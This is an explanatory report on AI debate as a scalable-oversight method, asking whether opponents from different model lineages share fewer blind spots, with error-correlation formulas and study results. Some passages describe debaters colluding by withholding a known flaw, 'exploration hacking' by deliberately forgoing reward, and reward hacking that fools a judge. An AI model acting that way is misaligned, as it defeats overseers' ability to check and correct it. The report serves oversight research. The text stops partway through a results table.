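# Using differently trained or heterogeneous opponents in AI debate

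## What is AI debate, and why does the choice of opponent matter?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisor could not settle alone. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and each earns reward by convincing the judge at the other's expense. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is an approach to what researchers now call scalable oversight, which means giving useful feedback to a system whose work people can no longer check directly. The two debaters are usually copies of one model because this helps match their strength, but it also means that the system looking for errors has had the same training as the system that made them.

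### The rules of the game

In the simplest version, both debaters receive a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge then reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The rewards are zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge need not have thought of passports, and nobody has to list every consideration. The debate follows one line of argument through a huge tree of possible ones, and strong debaters each steer it towards the point that most damages the other's case. Similarly,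 a Go novice can learn from a game between two masters, because the final score is easy to count even though the moves are too advanced for the novice to understand.

A little notation shows where the opponent comes in. Let H(q, x, y) equal 1 if the judge, having read the question q, Alice's statement x and Bob's reply y, sides with Alice, and 0 otherwise. With perfect play in a two-turn debate, Alice wins exactly when

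∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when there is a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in the complexity class PSPACE. The same judge, checking the answer of a single system, could settle only the problems in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe to be much smaller. These results assume that Bob has every reply available. A real opponent has fewer, and "for every y" shrinks to "for every y that this opponent can find and will actually put to the judge". Irving and colleagues are open about this gap between theory and practice: their central claim, that in this game lying is harder than refuting a lie, is an empirical one.

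They meant debate as a way to train models. After each debate the judge's verdict becomes a reward, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the debaters' weights (the numbers that fix how a model responds) so that winning arguments become more likely. After training, a user can take the opening answer and skip the argument. Debate can also be used to check a single answer, with no change to the weights and the transcript serving only to help the judge decide. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies this use, with a critic commenting on an answer from a model stronger than the judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) combines the two uses. It describes a hypothetical AI research agent that developers train by debate. They then put its finished paper through several more debates and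 use the paper only if it is judged true in all of them. A poor opponent lets one wrong answer through when debate is used as a check, but in training it shapes what the other debater learns.

### Assigned answers, critics and consensus

In one common form of debate, the experimenter assigns each debater an answer to defend. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. The experimenters had to require each debater to keep a consistent position, because models that have learned to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same one. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6%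 after it, while weaker language models showed no comparable gain in most settings.

The other common form has a proposer, which gives an answer, and a critic, which looks for faults in it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google Gemini model this way on competition-style mathematics. The proposer wrote a solution, the critic argued against it, and a smaller Gemini model with fixed weights voted eight times on whether the proposer's answer was right. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remainder, so six votes for the proposer gave them 0.75 and 0.25. Each side reasoned before it wrote, and neither the judge nor the other side saw that reasoning. When trained without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge and its accuracy fell. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable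 for much longer and raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points.

The proposer–critic form depends more on the quality of the opponent, because if the critic finds nothing, the judge has only the proposal to consider. When each side is assigned an answer, the judge at least sees a rival answer, even if its defender argues badly.

Much of the literature uses "debate" to mean something else, which this report calls consensus debate. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Their rewards are not opposed, and often a final vote takes the place of a judge. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) examines groups of three copies of one model answering multiple-choice questions. In a replay of held-out cases, discussion corrected a wrong majority 804 times and turned a correct majority into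 a wrong one 251 times. Such findings are evidence about whether models can learn from each other's answers, but much weaker evidence about a critic whose reward depends on the proposer losing.

### Why the 2018 proposal pits a model against itself

Irving and colleagues recommend self-play, in which a model trains against itself or its own earlier versions, as successful Go and chess programs had done. They argue that debate needs debaters of roughly equal strength. If one debater is much stronger, it may be able to tell lies that the other cannot refute, and the judge then learns nothing from the weaker debater's failure to object. Using the same model weights for both sides removes this difference in strength. Self-play also increases the difficulty gradually, because two untrained debaters start by competing only with each other, and each improvement on one side makes the other's task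 harder.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical study of the same game, raises the corresponding worry that the stronger debater will win even when the facts favour the weaker one. The Elo gap, borrowed from chess, is a common measure of this difference in strength. For a gap of d points, the stronger player's expected share of wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), or about 76% for 200 points and 91% for 400.

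However, giving both debaters the same weights does not make their positions equal. The debater who speaks second may have an advantage. To offset it, Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous statements, two debates on each question with the order swapped, or a handicap like the compensation the second player gets in Go. Proposing and criticising are also different jobs. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, before they set a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem, even though the proposer had the same weights, because the judge favoured longer arguments. The matched-strength argument therefore applies to what the two sides know and how well they reason, but not to how often each will win.

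The 2018 paper also considers making the debaters even more alike by letting each see the other's earlier internal activations, the intermediate results of its computation. In effect, one agent would compete against itself. A deliberate lie would then be trivial to discover, though perhaps still hard to refute.

### An error that nobody raises

Suppose a proposer claims that a procedure always stops, and offers a forty-line proof. The procedure stops once a quantity called the gap falls below 1. Line 23 reads: "The gap shrinks at every step, so it must eventually fall below 1." This does not follow, because a gap that runs 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on shrinks at every step but never falls below 1. The judge would not spot the error unaided, but would understand it at once if the critic, which is a copy of the proposer, pointed to line 23.

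The critic may read line 23 and see nothing wrong with it, because training gave both debaters the same habit of treating "always shrinking" as "eventually small". Since its reward depends on finding a fault, the critic searches hard and objects to the notation in line 8. The judge dismisses the objection and accepts the proof. A shared blind spot is an error like this one, which neither debater raises because neither sees it.

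In the other version, the critic works out in its private reasoning that line 23 is false, but writes the same complaint about line 8 instead. This is collusion, meaning that debaters withhold valid criticism or otherwise cooperate to mislead the judge. Debaters can collude without exchanging messages and without their developers intending it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that AI systems may learn to collude simply because it benefits them. Opposed rewards are meant to remove that incentive, and Irving and colleagues warn against making them less opposed, because two debaters who were both rewarded for seeming honest could tell lies that agree. Even with opposed rewards, a critic might give up reward on purpose. Buhl and colleagues discuss this as exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain winning strategies, such as a good counterargument it does not want humans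 to know about, so that training will not reinforce them.

The judge reads the same transcript whether the critic cannot find the fault or colludes by staying silent about it, but the two problems need very different remedies. A critic that cannot find the fault needs knowledge or a habit of checking that the proposer lacks, which might come from different training, more time or a tool. A larger reward would not help it. A colluding critic already has the knowledge, so its developers have to change what it gains from silence or find a way to detect that it is withholding the fault. Buhl and colleagues suggest, among other tests, keeping one debater fixed while training its opponent further to beat it. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was not holding back. A new opponent might fix only one of the two problems.

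Obfuscated arguments are easy to confuse with blind spots, but here both debaters know that an argument contains a flaw, and neither has enough computation to find it. Training the debaters differently does not necessarily help with this, and Buhl and colleagues look to new debate rules for a solution. In the protocol they favour, one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability.

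Error correlation measures the blind spots two models share. It is how much more often they fail on the same questions than independent models with the same error rates would. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on 6%, the second model is a much poorer check on the first than its 10% error rate suggests.

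### How an opponent can differ

The smallest change is to the prompt, the written instructions a model receives. Debaters with shared weights already differ this way, since one is told to give a solution and another to criticize it. This difference can disappear during training. Kenton and colleagues prompted some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against them, but both kinds ended up behaving alike.

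The next option is to give the two debaters separate weights but train both from the same base model, the pretrained model that developers train further to make a debater. What one side learns as a critic then no longer interferes with what the other learns as a proposer, though storing both sets of weights takes twice the memory. Developers can also use a frozen critic, whose weights don't change while the proposer trains. But both sides still inherit everything the base model learned, including its mistakes.

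Training on different data is a deeper change, because it affects what a model can learn. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, develops a mathematical theory based only on this difference, in which debaters with identical training data gain nothing over a single model. A different architecture, or network design, changes how a model processes the same text. The largest change is to use a model from another developer, which usually differs in architecture, data and training methods, although developers draw on much of the same public text. A model's lineage consists of its developer, base model and training data. Lineage seems to affect which blind spots models share, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more strongly correlated errors among models with the same developer or base architecture.

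A debater can also face more than one opponent. In training, developers may keep a population, which is a set of debaters from which they draw an opponent for each debate. Its members might be earlier versions of the same model or models of quite different lineages. Irving and colleagues mention a pool of earlier versions as a guard against a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then one starts lying again and wins. They add that the pool may not work and is not always necessary. The first version of AlphaGo, a Go program, trained with such a pool, but its successors did not.

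Cross-play, in which debaters face opponents they did not train with or against, can show whether a skill works against an unfamiliar opponent. A related test pairs versions of the debaters from different points in one training run. Kenton and colleagues used this test because a steady win rate in self-play could mean either that both sides have stopped learning or that both are improving at the same pace. Their proposer kept improving against a fixed critic for roughly the first 40% of training.

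A single debate can also include several opponents, with a group of critics examining the same answer and the judge reading what each has found. The critics may be repeated samples from one model or models of different lineages. Irving and colleagues also sketch a version with a new pair of debaters at every step. Each debater is rewarded only for its own statement, so it has no reason to defend a lie told by an earlier debater on its side. This makes the judge's task harder, because judging a single statement is like finding the mistaken move in the middle of a game of Go, which is harder than saying who won.

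## How far do models with different training make the same mistakes?

A new opponent can catch a model's blind spot only if it doesn't share it. N-version programming, a software engineering method that dates from 1978, relies on the same condition. Separate programmers each write a program from one specification, and the system runs every version and takes a majority vote. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) explains that independent programmers should make different coding mistakes, so if one version out of three fails, the other two will outvote it. The cost of writing each program several times mostly limited the method to safety-critical systems. Now that language models write programs cheaply, people have begun to experiment with it again.

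Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program, and each version went through a million automated tests. Individually, the versions were extremely reliable, but Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, report that several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. The original experiment rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, according to its conclusion as quoted on Jack Ganssle's embedded systems blog. Some supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

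This was one program, so the size of the overlap may not carry over to other software, let alone language models. But it shows that separate authorship doesn't guarantee separate mistakes. Brilliant and colleagues also concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to prevent the faults behind these joint failures.

### How often two debaters both miss an error

Take a set of errors that a debate ought to expose. Let mA be the share that debater A misses and mB the share that debater B misses. For each error, write down 1 for a debater that misses it and 0 for a debater that sees it. This gives two columns of ones and zeros, and the correlation between them is

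r = (P − mA·mB) / √(mA(1−mA)·mB(1−mB)),

where P is the share of errors that both miss. Independent debaters would both miss a share mA·mB, so the numerator is the excess over independence. The denominator is the product of the two columns' standard deviations, and it keeps r between −1 and 1. Solving for P gives the chance that an error gets past both debaters:

P = mA·mB + r·√(mA(1−mA)·mB(1−mB)).

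If each debater misses 20% of errors, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16r. This is 4% at r = 0, 12% at r = 0.5 and 20% at r = 1, where the second debater adds nothing. When r is 0.5, the critic misses 60% of the errors that the proposer misses, which is three times its usual rate. The pair in the previous section, who each failed on 10% of questions and failed together on 6%, have an r of about 0.56.

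The same formula can compare a more accurate critic with one whose misses are less correlated with the proposer's. Suppose a developer replaces the critic that misses 20% (r = 0.5) with a weaker one that misses 40%. If the weaker critic's misses are independent of the proposer's, joint misses fall from 12% to 8%. If r is 0.3, they rise to about 14%, so the original critic would have been the better choice.

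When two debaters miss errors at different rates, r cannot reach 1. If one misses 20% of errors and the other misses 5%, they can have at most that 5% in common, so r can be no higher than about 0.46. A low r between a weak and a strong model may therefore mean only that the strong one misses few errors.

Some errors are hard for any reader to see, and this shared difficulty raises r just as shared training does. The joint miss rate is the same either way, but a differently trained opponent can remove only the part that comes from training. Almost all the evidence concerns models answering questions, whereas a critic has to find a fault in someone else's argument. A model that would have answered a question wrongly might still notice a bad step, and a model might miss a bad step that it would never have taken itself. The values of r below are therefore proxies for the r for finding faults,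 which is what matters in debate.

### What the measures count

The rate at which two models agree is a misleading measure of shared mistakes, because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors will both be right on 81% of questions. Error consistency, an older measure from research on image recognition, corrects for this. It takes the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, subtracts the share that their accuracies alone would produce, and divides by the largest excess possible. When the two models have equal miss rates, the result is exactly r, so it can be used directly in the formula. However, error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

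*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues, uses a simpler measure. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong. This excludes agreement on correct answers, but it also leaves out how often the models are wrong together, which is the quantity used in the formula.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that covers both. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

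κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For every question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products, then averages over all questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what independent models would show:

c_exp = p₁·p₂ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂)·(average of 1/(n−1)).

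Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options per question. The last factor comes from assuming that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and higher values mean their mistakes are more alike.

The differences are easiest to see with imaginary models. Each model in the pairs below is right on 80% of four-option questions and fully confident in every answer.

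| Pair | Both wrong | r | Same answer when both wrong | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses, random wrong options | 4% | 0 | 33% | 0 |
| Independent misses, always the same wrong option | 4% | 0 | 100% | 0.08 |
| Misses on the same questions, random wrong options | 20% | 1 | 33% | 0.62 |
| Identical answers | 20% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The second pair scores very badly on the measure in *Correlated Errors*, even though its models would rarely be wrong together. The third pair scores no worse than chance, but neither model is ever right when the other is wrong. Even the third pair is better for debate than identical models, because two different wrong answers give the judge a dispute to look into, while debaters with the same wrong answer may have nothing to argue about.

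Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even independent models will tend to choose the same ones, but all these baselines treat wrong options as equally tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) instead estimates chance agreement for each pair from the wrong answers of all the other models. This makes comparisons between pairs fairer, but it also counts a wrong answer largely as chance when nearly every model gives it. These are the worst shared errors when choosing a debate opponent, because few models would avoid them.

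### How much different models overlap

Kim and colleagues analyzed two large sets of multiple-choice answers. The first came from a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, a site that hosts openly available models, and covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice among the wrong answers. The second set came from Stanford's Helm leaderboard and covered 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. There the figure was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice.

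Their averages also allow a rough estimate of r. On Helm, an average pair of models from different companies gave the same answer on 69% of all questions, on 24% of those that at least one model missed, and on 60% of those that both missed. These rates are consistent with both models being right on about 59% of questions and both wrong on about 16%, with each missing about 29% overall. Independent models with that error rate would both be wrong on about 8% of questions, so r is roughly 0.4.

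The same arithmetic on the HuggingFace data gives about 0.45 for the average pair with different developers and base architectures, and about 0.63 for pairs that share both. If two debaters each miss 20% of errors, the formula gives joint miss rates of 11% and 14%. If these numbers carried over to debate, using a critic with a different developer and base architecture would help, but that critic would still miss more than half of what the proposer misses. Both estimates are averages over many pairs and include questions that are hard for all models.

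The pattern is similar for numerical questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines 15 small models making Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities that can't be looked up quickly. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from two different models. A second model is therefore a better check than a second answer from the same model, but the two models' errors are still far from independent.

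Sometimes every model in a study makes the same mistake. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four language models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, nearly 6%. If any two of these models had debated one of those questions, both would have started with the same wrong answer.

### Why a correlation between forecasts is not r

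The highest correlation in this literature comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model gave a probability, and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, and at 0.75 and 0.74 between Gemini and the other two, for a mean of 0.77. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro also calculated the correlations without the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The mean was then 0.78.

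The 0.77 correlation doesn't belong in the joint-miss formula, which needs a yes-or-no record of misses, because Spiro's errors are matters of degree. More seriously, both models' errors include the same outcome, which raises the correlation whatever the models do.

For example, suppose that half of all events happen, and that two forecasters pick probabilities at random, independently of the events and each other. Their picks average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Both forecasters' errors are 1 lower when an event happens than when it doesn't. The outcome contributes the same variance of 0.25 to both errors, and each forecaster's picks add only 0.04, so the errors correlate at 0.25/0.29, or about 0.86. That is higher than Spiro's figure, even though the forecasters chose independently. Spiro compares the result with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human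 forecasters, but the comparison holds only if the human studies calculated errors in the same way. The résumé task in *Correlated Errors*, in which 20 models rated how well applicants fitted jobs, has a similar problem, because both models' errors contain the same human rating.

Spiro's results include better evidence of a shared mistake. All three models overestimated the chance of an event, on average by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. One could get an r that fits the formula by counting every forecast on the wrong side of 50% as a miss and measuring how often two models miss together. The three models are several generations old, so the newest systems may behave differently.

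### Data, architecture and developer

The surveys compare finished models, which usually differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference is worth introducing.

The most systematic comparison is in *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021), which studied 82 image-recognition models. It compared a standard model with others that differed from it by increasing degrees, first in random starting point, then in training settings, architecture, training objective and finally dataset. The study mostly used models with 74–78% accuracy, so that unequal skill could not explain the results. At each step, there were more images that only the standard model or only the one compared with it recognised. Combining the standard model with one that differed in both objective and data raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.4%, even though the second model was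 slightly less accurate on its own.

This ranking suggests that data matters more than architecture. However, only two models differed in objective alone, and the models with the most different mistakes tended to have both a new objective and new data. The datasets also probably differed more than those of today's language models do. One group of models had learned from a fixed collection of labelled photographs, and the other from far larger collections that researchers had gathered separately, whereas two language-model developers may both start from the public web.

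For language models, the cleanest test of how training data affects shared mistakes would be to train the same architecture in the same way on two separate bodies of text. The large surveys did not do this, so their evidence is indirect. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rises more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow users' requests, than among base models. They suggest that this is because developers use similar instruction datasets. If so, much of the overlap enters late in training, where it is easier to change. But instruction tuning changes more than the data, so this explanation is still a guess.

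*Architecture* has had a more direct test, though a small one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which relate each word to all the earlier words in a text. Mamba is an alternative design that reads in sequence and carries forward a summary of fixed size. Goel and colleagues took a Mamba model and a transformer from the same developer's Falcon series, and compared them with transformers from Meta (Llama) and Mistral. All had seven or eight billion parameters. These are the CAPA scores:

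| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Among the base models, the two Falcons are the most alike despite their different architectures. Goel and colleagues conclude that a new architecture may not be enough to make models err differently, and that training data and fine-tuning may matter more. The table also gives some support to the view that architecture matters, because Falcon's Mamba model is much less similar to Llama and Mistral than Falcon's transformer is, and the gap is wide after instruction tuning. Differences in accuracy could explain some of this, since Goel and colleagues matched the Llama and Mistral models to the Mamba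 model on accuracy but did not report doing so for the Falcon transformer. A single Mamba family is too little evidence to dismiss the effect of architecture or to rely on it.

Kim and colleagues used a regression over about 60,000 pairs of HuggingFace models to estimate the effects of developer and architecture together. With accuracy, size and other features held constant, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to agreement when both models were wrong, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points. Models of similar size also agreed more. The regression predicts agreement of about 40% for an average pair that shares neither developer nor architecture and 54% for a pair that shares both, so most of the agreement remains when both differ.

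Many models on HuggingFace are other people's modifications of a popular base model, so two models with the same architecture often started from the same pretrained weights. The effect of a shared developer combines the effects of shared data, methods and staff. On Helm, where the regression could not include architecture because many models' architectures are secret, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. In the résumé task, the effect was too small to distinguish from noise. *Shared Item-Level Error* also found no clear difference between models of the same family and others, although with 15 small models it could easily have missed one.

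Models from different developers can also have a connection that isn't public. Kim and colleagues found that text-unicorn, from Google, and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models. Someone who paired them in a debate because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing.

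It therefore makes sense to test a possible opponent's mistakes directly, and Tieman and Markou offer a way to do this without knowing how a developer built the model. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much more a standard compression program could shrink two models' answers together than separately. Answers that follow similar patterns compress well together. They subtracted the part that came only from using the same characters to get a distance between the two models, then checked whether this distance predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

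More distant pairs of models overlapped less in their mistakes, though the effect was modest. The chance-corrected overlap was 0.167 for the closest pairs and 0.086 for the most distant, which was still above chance. With capability and similarity of meaning held constant, the rank correlation between distance and overlap was −0.22. Similarity of meaning did not help predict overlap, which was 0.141 for the pairs with the most similar meanings and 0.139 for those with the least similar. So two models that say different things in conversation may still fail on the same questions. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing distant models improves any joint system.

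### A judge that shares the debaters' mistakes

In most experiments the judge is also a language model and can share blind spots with either debater. Goel and colleagues measured how shared blind spots affect grading outside debate. They asked 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, once with answer options and once without. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong from their own knowledge, without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each judge.

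All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because better models deserve higher marks and also resemble good judges more. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

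Part of the explanation is probably that a judge without an answer key compares an answer with its own, so it accepts mistakes that it would have made. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this by using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer or family, and marked down more accurate ones, because it could not recognize correct answers that it would not have given.

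In a debate, this gives the proposer an advantage if the judge comes from the same lineage. A critic from another lineage may point out a real error and still lose because the judge makes the same mistake as the proposer. Changing only the critic might then achieve little. A good argument could overcome the judge's initial judgment, but these grading experiments did not include any arguments.

Goel and colleagues also trained models with 7–9 billion parameters on answers from smaller models that had already learned the task. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model improved more when its mistakes were less like the smaller model's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. This result applies only loosely to debate, because a debater does not learn by copying its opponent's answers, but it shows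 that a weaker model can have useful knowledge that a stronger one lacks.

### Do stronger models share more mistakes?

Debate is meant for systems that are more capable than their judges, so it matters whether models' mistakes overlap more as capability grows. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both of their benchmarks and in all 14 subjects of the larger one. Similarity was nearly the same at every level of question difficulty, with a slight rise for the hardest questions, so the trend does not arise only because the questions strong models still miss are the hard ones. A version of CAPA that ignores the models' probabilities showed the same trend, so greater confidence does not explain it either.

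Kim and colleagues found the same trend when they measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. On Helm, raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added about 14 points to this agreement, while sharing a developer added only 2. On HuggingFace, the same increase in accuracy added about 5 points. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may choose those more often. Agreement on a wrong answer therefore does not necessarily mean that two models share a defect in their training.

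It is not known whether the trend continues in 2026 models. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before. Tieman and Markou tested newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but their main analysis holds capability constant to isolate the effect of distance, so it does not test for this trend.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key would also distort a repeat of the earlier studies, and the distortion would grow as models improve. Suppose that the key is wrong on 2% of questions, that both models give the true answer to these, and that all their real mistakes are independent. If each model appears to miss 30% of questions, the faulty key produces an r of only 0.05, but if each appears to miss 5%, r is 0.39. On a test that models have almost mastered, a faulty key alone could therefore make r rise as models improve. This matters little for Goel and colleagues' result, because their models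 were far from mastering the benchmarks they chose. For 2026 models, researchers would need questions that these systems still often get wrong, with answers that experts have checked.

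## Do debates between different models give better answers?

Models from different developers make only some of the same mistakes, so a mixed pair should catch errors that two copies of one model would both miss. This improves the final answer only if the opponent also explains the error and the judge believes the explanation. Most experiments with mixed groups are consensus debates, but one recent study had a judge evaluate debates between mixed pairs.

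### Two mixed pairs before a weak judge

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) staged debates between different models before judges much weaker than the debaters. The debating pairs were GPT-4o (OpenAI) with Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic), and GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) with Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI). The judges were GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) and Gemma-3-4B (Google). The debates used expert-level multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Each model first answered alone, and the researchers kept the 620 questions that exactly one model in the pair got right.

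Each debater then defended its own answer for five rounds, in at most 150 words at a time, and could not concede. Jiang and colleagues ran the debates in both speaking orders, but the models never swapped sides.

The study compared debate with two other procedures. In double consultancy, each model argues for its answer without seeing what the other writes. In disagreement resolution, which Jiang and colleagues propose as an alternative to debate, the models work together to look for the point where they disagree, and either may adopt the other's answer. For comparison, the last row of the table shows the result of always accepting the stronger model's answer. All figures are the percentage of final answers that were correct.

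| Procedure | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Double consultancy | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Always trust the stronger model | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

The judges did far better with a debate than alone, but much of that gain probably came from being shown two answers, one of which was right, instead of having to choose among all the options. Choosing between the two at random would score 50%, about the same as debate. On Humanity's Last Exam, debate scored between 33% and 44%, so the judges mostly chose the wrong debater's answer or one that neither debater had defended. On average, the judges did better when they read two separate arguments than when the models replied to each other.

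This doesn't show that mixed debates fail, because Jiang and colleagues set out to compare procedures, not opponents. Their main comparison includes no debates between two copies of GPT-4o, or two copies of Claude, on the same questions. Without that control, we can't tell whether 49.2% is a good or bad score for an opponent from another model family.

The main benefit one would expect from a different opponent is that it gives a rival answer more often than a copy would. Jiang and colleagues also could not measure this benefit, because they kept only questions on which the models already disagreed. Their results cover only how well a judge settles those disputes.

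The results also depend on how strong the judge is. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the researchers added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three judges on each benchmark by how well they did alone. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judge, but debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the other two. People might do better than these judges, since Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges more than weak models.

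### What mixing adds to consensus debate

In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue for mixing models. They tested four published consensus debate methods on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. In the mixed version, the program randomly picked either GPT-4o-mini or Meta's Llama 3.1 70B each time an agent wrote a response. The mixed version of each method scored higher than the average of its two single-model versions, by 2.7% to 8.2%.

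These are relative gains over the average of the two single-model groups, and they are smaller when measured against the better group. With the simplest method, Society of Minds, in which models debate toward consensus and then vote, the mixed group scored 76.7%, the GPT-4o-mini group 74.3% and the Llama group 69.9%. The reported gain of 6.4% is 4.6 percentage points over the average of the two single-model groups, but only 2.4 points over the GPT-4o-mini group. A developer who has both models could use only the better one. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini on its own to reason step by step, it averaged 77.0%, slightly more than the best mixed group, and used one model call instead of about six.

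Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, directly compared mixed groups with the best single-model group. They drew the agents from a pool of small models with seven or eight billion parameters, and tested three methods on text questions and on questions with images. The methods were Society of Minds, which they call "LLM Debate"; DMAD, which gives each agent a different reasoning strategy; and Div-MAD, in which one agent plays devil's advocate against another.

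| Study and method | Weakest single-model group | Mixed group | Strongest single-model group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Society of Minds | 69.9 | 76.7 | 74.3 |
| Zhang, Exchange-of-Thought | 66.5 | 75.7 | 73.4 |
| Zhang, ChatEval | 69.6 | 75.1 | 74.8 |
| Zhang, AgentVerse | 68.4 | 74.0 | 75.7 |
| Li, LLM Debate, text | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Li, DMAD, text | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Li, Div-MAD, text | 45.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
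| Li, LLM Debate, images | 29.3 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Li, DMAD, images | 26.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 |
| Li, Div-MAD, images | 27.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 |

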